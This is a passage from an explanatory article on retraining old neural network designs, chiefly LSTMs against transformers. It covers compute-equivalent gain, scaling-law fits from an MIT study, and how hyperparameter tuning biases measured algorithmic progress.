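# Retraining historical neural architectures with modern training budgets and recipes

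## What retraining an old model measures

A retraining study rebuilds an older neural network design and trains it alongside a newer one to measure how much less computation the newer design needs for the same result. Most such studies concern language models, which predict the next piece of a text from what came before. These models have improved enormously since the early 2010s, both because developers used far more computation for training and because they found better ways to train. Training both designs from scratch, with the same data and known amounts of computation, can separate the effect of better methods from that of additional computation.

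### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in this arithmetic are its parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the network's errors. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the whole run, where each addition or multiplication counts as one. For most language models it is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of models, explains the factor of six. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the network makes a prediction, and working out the adjustments takes about twice as many operations.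 In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by this rule.

Researchers usually measure a language model's error by its loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. A model that always gave the right token one chance in ten would have a loss of about 2.3. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The lowest possible loss, called the irreducible loss, depends on the data and the tokenizer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the MIT study at the center of this subject, puts it at about 1.9 for C4,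 a large collection of web text. A perfect model's average uncertainty about the next token would then equal that of a choice among six or seven equally likely tokens.

What remains above the floor, the reducible loss, shrinks in a regular way as training compute grows:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, E the floor, C the training compute, and A and a are fitted constants. The scaling exponent a sets how fast the reducible loss, L − E, falls as compute grows. This scaling law describes training runs that use their compute efficiently. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that each compute budget has an optimal split between model size and amount of training text. The lowest losses at each budget form the compute-optimal frontier, which is a straight line with slope −a when L − E is plotted against C on logarithmic axes. The exponents are small. At a = 0.07, ten times the compute removes only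 about 15% of the reducible loss.

### LSTMs and transformers

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997, and it was standard for language before 2017. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and carries two lists of numbers from step to step: a cell state c, which serves as memory, and a hidden state h, from which it predicts the next token. At each step it computes three "gates", lists of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current token and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f scales down the old memory, the input gate i controls how much new content z enters, and the output gate o controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. *The Languini Kitchen* (Stanić, Ashley et al., 2023) gives the update as c_t = c_(t−1) ⊙ f_t + i_t ⊙ z_t and h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t), where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

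The transformer, introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), has no such running memory. For each token it computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. Attention compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of their values. In a language model, a mask hides later tokens so that the network cannot see the token it has to predict. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network also needs some encoding of each token's position. A small ordinary network then transforms each position separately, and the whole block repeats many times.

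Transformers suit modern hardware much better than LSTMs do. Graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of operations at once. An LSTM's gates at step t need the hidden state from step t−1, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive steps, however many processors are available. A transformer in training has the whole passage available and processes all positions together, using a few large matrix multiplications per layer. On one consumer graphics card, Stanić and colleagues measured about 1,460 tokens a second for a small LSTM and about 55,400 for a small transformer. Their LSTM ran as a plain loop, so some of the gap may be due to the code. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), the recurrent design also makes early information harder to retain, because information from the first token must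 survive every intermediate step to influence the last one, and gates only slow its decay.

A FLOP count does not capture this kind of slowness, because an LSTM that leaves most of a processor idle takes longer without performing more operations.

### Compute-equivalent gain

If an old method reaches a certain loss with 10^18 FLOP and a new method reaches the same loss with 2 × 10^17, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 5, meaning that the old method needs five times as much training compute for the same performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term to compare improvements that developers add after training, such as access to a calculator, on a common scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to training methods.

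The gain from a new method can vary with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of compute. Their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) function, f(C), is defined so that the old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C/f(C). A stated multiplier is the value of f at one chosen C, so it depends on both that reference compute and the reference algorithm, which is the old method in the comparison.

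Two invented pairs of scaling curves show why the distinction matters. Take an old design whose reducible loss is 3.0 at 10^16 FLOP and falls with exponent 0.07. The first new design has the same exponent and needs a fifth of the compute. On logarithmic axes the two lines run parallel, and the horizontal distance between them is a factor of 5 everywhere. The second new design also needs a fifth of the compute to match the old one at 10^16 FLOP, but its exponent is 0.10. Its line is steeper, and the distance widens. Setting the two scaling laws equal gives

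f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a_new) · C^(1 − a_old/a_new)

which here grows as C^0.3, or about twofold for every tenfold increase in compute.

| Old design's compute (FLOP) | Its reducible loss | Multiplier, parallel lines | Multiplier, steeper new line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.00 | 5 | 5 |
| 10^18 | 2.17 | 5 | 20 |
| 10^20 | 1.57 | 5 | 79 |
| 10^22 | 1.14 | 5 | 315 |

A single measurement at 10^16 FLOP could not distinguish the two new designs. At 10^13 FLOP, the design with the steeper line has a multiplier of about 0.6, so the old design is the better choice. Real comparisons can look like the second pair. Gundlach and colleagues found a 7.9-fold gap between LSTMs and transformers at one level of reducible loss and a 29-fold gap at a lower one.

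When the slopes differ, "the multiplier at 10^18 FLOP" is ambiguous because either design could have that budget. In the table, the old design has it, and the multiplier is 20. Davidson and colleagues instead give the new method the budget and calculate how much compute the old one would need to match it. On the same two lines, that multiplier is about 72. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know which design's budget was fixed.

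### Why published models are not enough

Ho and colleagues compared existing models, which takes less compute than retraining old ones. From more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their paper extrapolates this to a roughly 22,000-fold reduction over 2014 to 2023, though Gundlach and colleagues give the period as 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and did not directly observe a gain that large in their data.

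Such a comparison cannot show where the gain came from, because published models differ in too many ways at once. Their developers used different training text, tokenizers and evaluation procedures, and tuned the models with different amounts of care. New methods and larger budgets also arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate with a statistical fit. Ho and colleagues themselves recommend experiments for judging specific innovations. In an experiment, a researcher can give an LSTM and a transformer the same text, and can train either at a compute level that nobody tried at the time.

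### Choices in a retraining study

The experimenter must first choose which old design to rebuild, usually from several candidates. "LSTM", for example, covers networks of one or more layers and a family of later variants. Gundlach and colleagues used a one-layer LSTM modeled on good practice from 2017 and excluded later variants. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, picked one openly published recipe for each year they studied, from GPT-2 for 2019 to OLMo-2 for 2025. They warn that their multipliers are "pretty sensitive" to these choices.

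Deciding how closely to reproduce an old model is harder, because its recipe contains accidents as well as ideas. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes through their data, the figure would have been 30, so nearly a third of the measured gain depends on when they chose to stop. Stanić and colleagues departed much further from the original LSTM by cutting the link from the previous hidden state to the gates. This let most of the computation run in parallel and raised the speed to about 11,100 tokens a second, which made their experiments feasible, but the resulting "quasi-LSTM" is a different network from the historical one.

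Researchers normally keep the data and tokenizer fixed across the comparison. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary makes each prediction harder but leaves fewer predictions to make, so losses under two tokenizers are not directly comparable. Stanić and colleagues correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens. Patel and Han deliberately varied the training data, so they could not use loss to compare their models. They used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks and accepted noisier results. Some fixed settings also favor one architecture. Ho and colleagues note that transformers may gain more over recurrent networks on long passages, so Gundlach and colleagues' experiment on 128-token passages could understate what the transformer contributed.

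Every design also needs tuning, especially of its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. When the scaling exponent is small, even a small increase in loss from poor tuning greatly inflates the estimate of compute needed. With an exponent of 0.07, an old model whose reducible loss comes out 5% too high appears to need twice as much compute as it does, because 1.05^(1/0.07) is about 2. An error of 10% inflates the estimate almost fourfold. Newer designs usually come with years of accumulated advice on their settings, so mistakes are more likely with the old model, where they exaggerate progress.

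Estimates of training compute depend on the counting method. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of processors and their estimated speed, which gave 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for their larger transformer. Epoch AI counted the operations in the same model and got about 7 × 10^18, less than a third as many. Errors shared by two estimates cancel in their ratio, but only if the experimenter counts both models the same way. For small models, it also matters whether N includes the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Gundlach and colleagues used, this table holds 12.9 million of the 29 million parameters in their largest transformer. Stanić and colleagues would replace FLOP with hours on a reference processor, a measure that penalizes the LSTM for leaving hardware idle. Hours are useful for estimating what training will cost, but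 they vary with the hardware and the quality of the code.

The experimenter must also choose the loss at which to measure the multiplier. Both designs have to reach it, because if the old one levels off at a higher loss, no amount of compute is enough and the multiplier is undefined. Choosing a loss that models trained with little compute can reach keeps the comparison inside the measured range. But if the two designs' loss-versus-compute lines have different slopes, this choice also gives a smaller multiplier than a frontier developer would get.

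These choices lead to two different experiments. One keeps the old architecture but otherwise uses a modern recipe, including a current optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments), learning-rate schedule and initialization. Any improvement that helps both networks equally cancels out of the ratio, leaving the handicap of the architecture itself. The other experiment also restores the old recipe, so it measures how far all the methods of that time together fall short of today's. If a new architecture were worth a factor of 5 and better training methods an independent factor of 3, the first experiment would give 5 and the second 15. The LSTM of Gundlach and colleagues belongs mostly to the first kind. They trained it with AdamW, a modern optimizer, and a modern learning-rate schedule, and left out the dropout (random switching-off of units during training) that its 2017 model relied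 on. Patel and Han come closer to the second kind with their dated recipes, though they too gave every model the same tokenizer and passage length, and they ran new searches for most of the learning rates.

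## The MIT scaling experiment with LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues ran their scaling experiment because tests at a single small scale had accounted for so little of the 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. Undoing the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 in a small model increased the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and adding published estimates for methods they had not tested brought the total to less than 100. A small-scale test would miss most of any gains that grow with compute, so the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and compared how quickly each design's loss fell.

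### Models and training

The experiment uses three network designs. The Modern Transformer is a small version of today's standard network, and the Retro Transformer is the same network with older versions of four components. The LSTM mostly follows settings that Melis and colleagues published in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rates as carefully as those of the transformers.

The researchers trained all the models on a sample of C4, tokenized with GPT-2's tokenizer, in batches of 64 passages of 128 tokens each. They set aside another 500,000 tokens for measuring the loss. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. The experiments ran on eight V100 graphics processors. The researchers counted operations by running a profiler on one batch and multiplying the result by the number of training steps.

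The researchers varied model size mainly by changing the width, or hidden size, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. Widths ranged from 32 to 256 for the transformers and from 32 to 384 for the LSTMs. The transformers had one layer for every 16 units of width, so the smallest had two layers and about 1.6 million parameters, and the largest had sixteen layers and about 29 million. The LSTMs had a single layer at every width, because adding a second made them worse at both the smallest and the largest sizes the researchers tried. Even the largest of these models is small for a language model, since the smallest in the study by Hoffmann and colleagues had 70 million parameters.

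At these sizes, almost all of an LSTM's parameters are in its token table, which the network uses both to turn input tokens into vectors and to score every possible next token. At a width of 256, the table has 12.9 million parameters, about 96% of the total, while the recurrent layer has only about half a million. Nearly all of the LSTM's arithmetic therefore goes into scoring the vocabulary.

### From training curves to a frontier

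Each training run gives a curve of loss against the compute used so far. A narrow model's loss falls early and then levels off, while a wide model's loss starts falling later, because each token takes more operations, but ends lower. The lowest loss on any curve at each compute level gives an estimate of the compute-optimal frontier. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same idea in one of their three methods, smoothing and interpolating their curves and then finding the lowest one at each of 1,500 compute levels.

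The length of the runs affects this edge. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and Gundlach and colleagues chose 40 so that no run would stop before its most efficient stretch. Stopping too early would leave a gap in the frontier, and the estimate there would be too high. They reasoned that running too long doesn't distort the estimate, because by then a larger model has a lower loss at the same compute, so the extra points are not part of the frontier.

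The researchers kept the frontier points at or above 10^16 FLOP, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from each, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes to find the coefficient A and exponent a of each design's scaling law.

The value of 1.9 came from an earlier fit in which the floor could vary between 1.3 and 2.2. The fitted floor was close to 1.9 for the LSTM and both transformers, as expected if the floor is a property of the text.

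### The fitted lines and the gap between them

The table gives the three fits. The last two columns are arithmetic on the published exponents.

| Design | Coefficient A | Exponent a | Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19.3% | about 1,700 times |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 18.5% | about 2,400 times |
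| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14.3% | about 31,000 times |

At 10^16 FLOP, the lowest compute in the fit, the lines give a reducible loss of 2.80 for the Modern Transformer, 2.82 for the Retro Transformer and 3.36 for the LSTM. The LSTM is therefore worse at this compute despite its smaller coefficient A, which is the reducible loss extrapolated to a single FLOP, too little compute to train any network.

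The lines for the two transformers are nearly parallel. Calculated from the rounded coefficients, the Modern Transformer's multiplier over the Retro version is about 1.1 at 10^16 FLOP and 1.2 at 10^17. The exponent rises by 0.022 from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer and by 0.004 from the Retro to the Modern. Most of the change in slope therefore came with the transformer itself rather than with later refinements.

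Gundlach and colleagues report a 7.9-fold gap between the LSTM and the Modern Transformer at a reducible loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3) and a 29-fold gap at a reducible loss of 2.5.

A reader can roughly reproduce these gaps by solving each scaling law for compute:

C = (A / reducible loss)^(1/a)

For a reducible loss of 2.5, the Modern Transformer needs (86.2/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP, and the LSTM needs (39.7/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 8.4 × 10^17. The ratio is 25 instead of 29. At a loss of 3.4, it is 6.8 instead of 7.9. Rounding is enough to explain the differences, because the exponents are so small that a slight change in one greatly changes the result. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.0675 instead of 0.067, it would need about a quarter less compute at a loss of 2.5.

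The first version of the paper, from November 2025, put the two gaps at 6.28 and 26. Much of the commentary predates the revision. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organization Forethought in August 2026, quotes gaps of about 6 and 28. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract in the program of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, also still gives the first version's total gain of 6,930 for the period to 2023.

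### A multiplier that grows with compute

The CEG function follows from the two fitted lines. Suppose that an LSTM trains with compute C and a Modern Transformer with a smaller amount C′, and that they reach the same loss. With the subscript L for the LSTM and T for the transformer, their reducible losses are equal:

A_L · C^(−a_L) = A_T · C′^(−a_T)

Solving for the transformer's compute gives

C′ = (A_T / A_L)^(1/a_T) · C^(a_L/a_T)

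The ratio of the exponents, 0.067/0.093, is about 0.72. When the LSTM's budget grows tenfold, the transformer needs only 10^0.72, or about 5.3 times, as much compute as before to keep up. Its advantage therefore grows by a factor of 10/5.3, or about 1.9. Dividing C by C′ gives the multiplier directly:

f(C) = C/C′ = (A_L / A_T)^(1/a_T) · C^(1 − a_L/a_T) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28

In their main statistical model, Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of progress multiplies a language model's effective parameters and effective data by a fixed factor, regardless of the language model's size. They knew that recurrent networks and transformers might have different scaling exponents, and they tested versions of the statistical model that allowed the exponents to differ or change. Those versions predicted held-out results almost as well as the main one, so the data they had collected from published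 models could not really settle which assumption was correct.

### Which model has the stated budget

The function f takes the LSTM's compute as its input. Starting from the transformer's compute instead means solving the same equation for C, which gives a different function:

g(C′) = C/C′ = (A_L / A_T)^(1/a_L) · C′^(a_T/a_L − 1) ≈ 0.0000094 · C′^0.39

Here the multiplier grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. The table evaluates both functions at the same budgets, using the rounded coefficients. The paper does not report these multipliers.

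| Stated budget (FLOP) | Multiplier if the LSTM has this budget | Multiplier if the transformer has this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7.1 | 15 |
| 10^17 | 14 | 37 |
| 10^18 | 26 | 91 |
| 10^20 | 93 | 540 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 365 | 3,600 |

The last budget is the one Gundlach and colleagues use for the largest models of 2023. A transformer would need about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 365 times less compute, to match an LSTM trained with that budget. An LSTM would need about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3,600 times more, to match a transformer trained with it. The second factor is larger because it compares the designs at a much lower loss, where the lines are farther apart.

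Either convention can be sensible, depending on the question. Fixing the old model's compute suits someone who starts from an old result and wants to know how little compute current methods would need to reproduce it. Fixing the new model's compute suits someone who starts from a current model and wants to know how much compute the old design would have needed to match it. Davidson and colleagues fix the new model's compute.

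Gundlach and colleagues define their function in terms of the old model's compute, but their extrapolations to 2023 seem to treat the budget as the new model's compute. In the first version of the paper, the separate gains between the LSTM and the Modern Transformer at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP multiply to about 3,500, close to the larger figure in the table. Using the same budget in the formal definition would give a result about ten times smaller.

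Giving the loss, as the paper does for its gaps of 7.9 and 29, avoids the problem, since one loss determines both budgets.

### How far the data extend

Most of the budgets in the table are far larger than anything the researchers trained. The 6ND rule gives a rough estimate of 2 × 10^17 FLOP for the largest transformer, which has 29 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter. The estimate for an LSTM of width 384, which has about 20 million parameters, is about 10^17 FLOP. The profiler's totals may differ somewhat from these estimates.

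On its fitted line, however, the LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a reducible loss of 2.5. The 29-fold gap therefore seems to depend on extrapolating the LSTM's line to about eight times the compute of its largest run. The extrapolation is small compared with the five orders of magnitude between these runs and the budgets of 2023, but it makes the 29-fold figure a less direct measurement than it appears.

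The smaller gap, 7.9, comes from below the range of the fit, since both fitted lines reach a reducible loss of 3.4 below 10^16 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues did have training curves to compare at this loss, and they note that using individual curves instead of the fitted lines gives a gap of 5.9.

The result is best supported between these two points. At 10^17 FLOP, about the budget of the largest LSTM, the fitted lines give a multiplier of 14. The experiment is good evidence that small transformers need several times less compute than this LSTM. It also supports a multiplier that roughly doubles, from between 6 and 8 to about 14, as LSTM compute increases about tenfold, and a constant multiplier would fit the data poorly.

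It is much harder to say whether the growth continues at the same rate. A power law and a gently bending curve look almost the same over a tenfold range, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in the frontier of much larger transformers. The token table also holds an unusually large share of the LSTMs' parameters at this scale. The table grows in proportion to the width, while the recurrent layer grows with its square, so a single layer would have as many parameters as the table only at a width of about 6,300. The experiment therefore measured the LSTM's slope where widening the network mostly meant enlarging the table. A large LSTM with most of its parameters in the recurrent layers might have a steeper or flatter slope.

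### What the confidence intervals leave out

The paper's confidence intervals for the exponents are narrow, but they measure only how precisely the points determine a line, assuming the points themselves are right. They do not account for errors that shift many points together.

The points on this frontier are also not fully independent, because neighboring points often come from the same training run, with the same starting weights and learning rate. By the 6ND rule, only models at least about 128 units wide train long enough to reach 10^16 FLOP, so each line is based on a handful of networks.

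The learning-rate schedule is a likely source of error for both the LSTM and the Modern Transformer. Both used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually until the planned end of the run. Much of the benefit comes late, when smaller updates let the model settle. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a loss taken from the middle of a long schedule is higher than the loss of a model whose schedule ends at that point. They trained every model size with four schedule lengths, and all the points on their frontier came from the last 15% of a run. In a run of 40 tokens per parameter, the learning rate is still about 60% of its peak after 20 tokens per parameter.

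The longer runs that Gundlach and colleagues chose to avoid one error may therefore have introduced another, and both frontiers are probably somewhat too high. The ratio between the two designs would stay the same if the schedule raised both frontiers by the same proportion of compute. It would change if LSTMs and transformers are most efficient at different points in a run. The usual figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from transformers and may not apply to LSTMs.

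The assumed floor matters less. Gundlach and colleagues cite other estimates for web text that range from 1.68 to 2.01, including one of 1.87 for C4 itself. Lowering the floor from 1.9 to 1.7 reduces the transformer's exponent to about 0.086 and the LSTM's to about 0.063, measured near the middle of the range. Both exponents fall by similar proportions, so their ratio hardly changes, and the multiplier would grow as C^0.27 instead of C^0.28. A floor of 2.0 would make it C^0.29.

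Settings that suited small LSTMs better than large ones would distort the result more. Suppose the largest LSTM could have had a reducible loss 5% lower with better settings, while the LSTM at 10^16 FLOP could not have been improved. Over a tenfold range of compute, that would raise the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to about 0.089, the same as the Retro Transformer's. The points would still lie close to a straight line, so the interval would be just as narrow. An equal 5% error at every size would change only the size of the gap, not the slope.

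The intervals also cannot reflect choices that stayed the same throughout the experiment. For example, every LSTM had one layer, and training propagated its errors back through at most 32 tokens at a time, although the passages were 128 tokens long. The transformer could learn from the whole passage at once. If longer training spans help large LSTMs more than small ones, part of the measured difference in slope is due to this 32-token limit.

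Outside evidence is the best check on errors of this kind, and the transformer has more of it. Gundlach and colleagues point to experiments by Porian and colleagues (2024), who used the same tokenizer on slightly different data and found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. The Modern Transformer's 0.093 is at the low end of that range. Hoffmann and colleagues found a much larger exponent, 0.154, with a different tokenizer and different data, so comparing absolute values means little unless the setups are similar. For LSTMs, Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling. They accept that a full search over settings at every size might find a steeper line for the LSTM, and that better settings could shrink the gaps or even change the scaling relationship.

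## Tuning an old baseline fairly

Before training a network, a researcher chooses its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the network processes between adjustments) and the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters toward zero). Poor choices leave a network with a higher loss than its design could reach. In a comparison between an LSTM and a transformer, this extra loss looks like a weakness of the design.

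### How small errors grow

If poor tuning raises a network's reducible loss by a fraction x, the network seems to need (1 + x)^(1/a) times as much compute as it does, where a is its scaling exponent. For the LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained, a 5% increase in reducible loss doubles the compute it seems to need. At 10^17 FLOP, that increase is only 0.14 in a total loss of about 4.8.

The table shows the results of applying the formula to the fitted lines for the LSTM and the Modern Transformer. The last column shows what would remain of the 29-fold gap if only the LSTM had the error.

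| Excess reducible loss | Overstatement of LSTM's compute | Overstatement of transformer's compute | Gap after correcting the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.16 times | 1.11 times | 25 |
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 22 |
| 5% | 2.1 times | 1.7 times | 14 |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 2.8 times | 7 |

Equal errors in the two networks do not quite cancel, because the LSTM's flatter line magnifies them more. If both had 5% too much reducible loss, the gap would still be about 20% too large. The same error in the transformer alone would make the gap too small.

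Better settings could therefore greatly shrink the gap, but they seem much less likely to close it. At 10^17 FLOP, the LSTM's reducible loss would have to fall by about a fifth to match that of a transformer with the same compute.

### The learning-rate search

Gundlach and colleagues searched over one setting, the learning rate, and followed the same procedure for each design. At each of eleven widths from 32 to 256, they trained the network with eight learning rates, each about 1.8 times the one before, so that the highest was about 56 times the lowest. A trial lasted for about one training token per parameter, or 5% of what Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. They then fitted a parabola to the eight final losses:

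L = p(ln η)² + q ln η + r

Here η is the learning rate, and p, q and r are fitted constants. The parabola's lowest point, at ln η = −q/(2p), is the estimated best rate, which can lie between two of the rates they tried. If the parabola had no minimum within the range, they took the best of the eight rates. They then fitted a power law relating the best rate to the number of parameters outside the token table, and used it to set the rate for every full run.

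Each design got the same tuning effort, but the range of widths used for tuning covered all the transformers and only some of the LSTMs. The four widest LSTMs, from 288 to 384, had to train with extrapolated learning rates. Those four strongly influence the upper end of the LSTM's line, where a wrong learning rate would flatten it most.

The trials were also much shorter than the full runs, which lasted for 40 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues cite *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) for the parabola method, but that paper's main finding is that longer runs need lower learning rates. In its tests, reusing a rate from shorter runs in longer ones gave an error of more than 250%. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports only a slight decline in the best learning rate for two much larger transformers, so the size of the effect varies.

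The rates in the MIT study may therefore be too high throughout. Trials and full runs both lengthen in proportion to model size, so if the best rate falls as a power of run length, every rate is too high by roughly the same factor. Even so, the error would not raise every model's loss by the same amount. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are very sensitive to their hyperparameters and that this sensitivity fades with scale. A shared error would then raise the loss of the smallest models most and make a fitted line too steep. The effect may also differ between LSTMs and transformers.

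Other settings stayed fixed at every size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned eight settings of AdamW, the optimizer in the MIT study, on transformers of 130 million parameters and up, and found four whose best values change with scale: the learning rate, the batch size, the weight decay and the length of the warmup (the initial period when the learning rate rises to its peak). In one search, changing only the warmup and batch size lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. A search over the learning rate alone would miss this gain, which is worth having when every 1% of reducible loss counts.

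### The LSTM's other settings

Most of the LSTM's remaining settings come from *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), an unusually careful study of LSTM training. Like Melis and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues used a version of the Adam optimizer without its running average of past gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each parameter. They sent errors back through at most 32 tokens, close to the limit of 35 that Melis and colleagues used for word-level models. But they used a smooth learning-rate schedule, whereas Melis and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth whenever the loss on held-out text stopped improving.

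Gundlach and colleagues also left out dropout. Melis and colleagues had trained on small collections of text, which a network can memorize, and dropout helps to prevent this. Memorization is a minor problem with a large supply of web text. To check the effect of dropout, Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM of width 64 with and without it, tuning the learning rate for each. The loss was 6.5 with the 2017 dropout settings and 5.9 without dropout. The loss above the floor of 1.9 therefore fell from 4.6 to 4.0, which on the LSTM's fitted line is equivalent to about eight times the compute. This estimate is rough because both losses lie far above the range of the fit, but it is about as large as the 7.9-fold gap between the LSTM and the transformer. If the researchers had copied the old dropout settings, they might have reported a gap several times larger.

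The choice of a single layer is well supported at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues gave the two-layer LSTM they rejected its own learning-rate search, and it also had a smaller scaling exponent. Melis and colleagues had also found one layer best at 10 million parameters, but at 24 million their best LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, had four layers. Their deeper networks had extra connections that add together the outputs of all the layers, which makes training easier. A plain two-layer LSTM lacks these connections, so its poor results are weaker evidence about the best deep LSTM.

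A more promising omission is the down-projection, a small layer that shortens the LSTM's output before the network scores the vocabulary, so that a wide recurrent layer can work with a narrow token table. Melis and colleagues made this layer an option in their tuning search, and it helped shallow LSTMs considerably, especially on WikiText-2, which has the larger vocabulary. The token table and recurrent layer account for all the parameters of the LSTMs in the MIT study, so those LSTMs had no down-projection.

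With a down-projection, the researchers could have used less compute to score the vocabulary and more in the recurrent layer. Transformers of this size might also benefit from a narrower table, but the table holds a smaller share of their parameters. Melis and colleagues compared networks with equal numbers of parameters rather than equal compute, so their result doesn't show how much a down-projection would change the MIT study's gap. It does show that the LSTM baseline lacked a specific improvement that was known in 2017.

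Melis and colleagues also measured how much borrowed settings can worsen results. A one-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 76.3 on WikiText-2 with settings chosen for the Penn Treebank, and 65.9 with settings chosen for WikiText-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the difference in loss is about 0.15. On the MIT study's line, a difference of that size at 10^17 FLOP would be equivalent to about doubling the LSTM's compute. C4 differs from both of these datasets much more than they differ from each other, and the LSTM's weight decay and optimizer settings came from the earlier work without a new search.

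Gundlach and colleagues concede that "golden" hyperparameters might change their result. They point out that researchers took years to work out how best to scale transformers, and that another architecture might need a similar effort.

### Old designs that won after tuning

The same 2017 paper is a good reason to take the possibility seriously. Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent designs with better reported results. One was the recurrent highway network, which processes each word in several steps, and the other was a cell that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. The researchers tuned six or seven settings for each design with Google's Vizier, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose each new one.

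On the Penn Treebank, the published perplexities were 65.4 for the highway network and 64.0 for the automatically designed cell, each with about 24 or 25 million parameters. An LSTM of similar size had scored 78.4 in 2014. After retuning, the highway network reached 62.2, the automatically designed cell 59.7 and the LSTM 58.3. The LSTM's improvement came partly from newer forms of dropout and a shared table for input and output, not from tuning alone. But both newer designs had already benefited from more recent practice, and their advantage disappeared once the LSTM did too. Melis and colleagues thought the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. They considered this nearly unavoidable when developing a model.

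Melis and colleagues ran about 1,500 trials to tune a four-layer LSTM, while the MIT study used eight at each size. They also retrained their best models from new random starting points to check that they had not picked lucky runs, and concluded that a difference of one perplexity point was reliable.

The LSTM won these comparisons on small datasets and against other recurrent networks. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) reports that attempts to apply one of the well-tuned LSTM recipes to larger word-level datasets had not succeeded. The LSTM's wins show that an old design can be badly underrated, but they give little reason to expect it to catch up with a transformer on web text.

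The amount of tuning can also decide which design wins a comparison. In *Show Your Work*, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) proposed plotting results against the search budget. Suppose a researcher tries n settings at random and keeps the best. If P(V ≤ v) is the chance that one trial scores at most v, the chance that the best of n scores at most v is P(V ≤ v)^n. Researchers can therefore use the results of a single search to estimate the expected best score for any smaller number of trials, without further training.

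In a comparison of two programs that judge the sentiment of sentences, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored higher with fewer than ten tuning trials, while a neural network scored higher with more. In another example, the number of trials needed to match a set of published results ranged from two for a simple baseline to twenty for the newly proposed model. A reader who sees only each method's best score can't tell how many trials it took.

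Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and they derived an unbiased replacement. The original team answered in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) that biased estimates led to fewer wrong conclusions than unbiased ones about which of two models was better. Neither side disputes the main point, that the ranking can depend on the budget.

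### Optimizers and weak baselines

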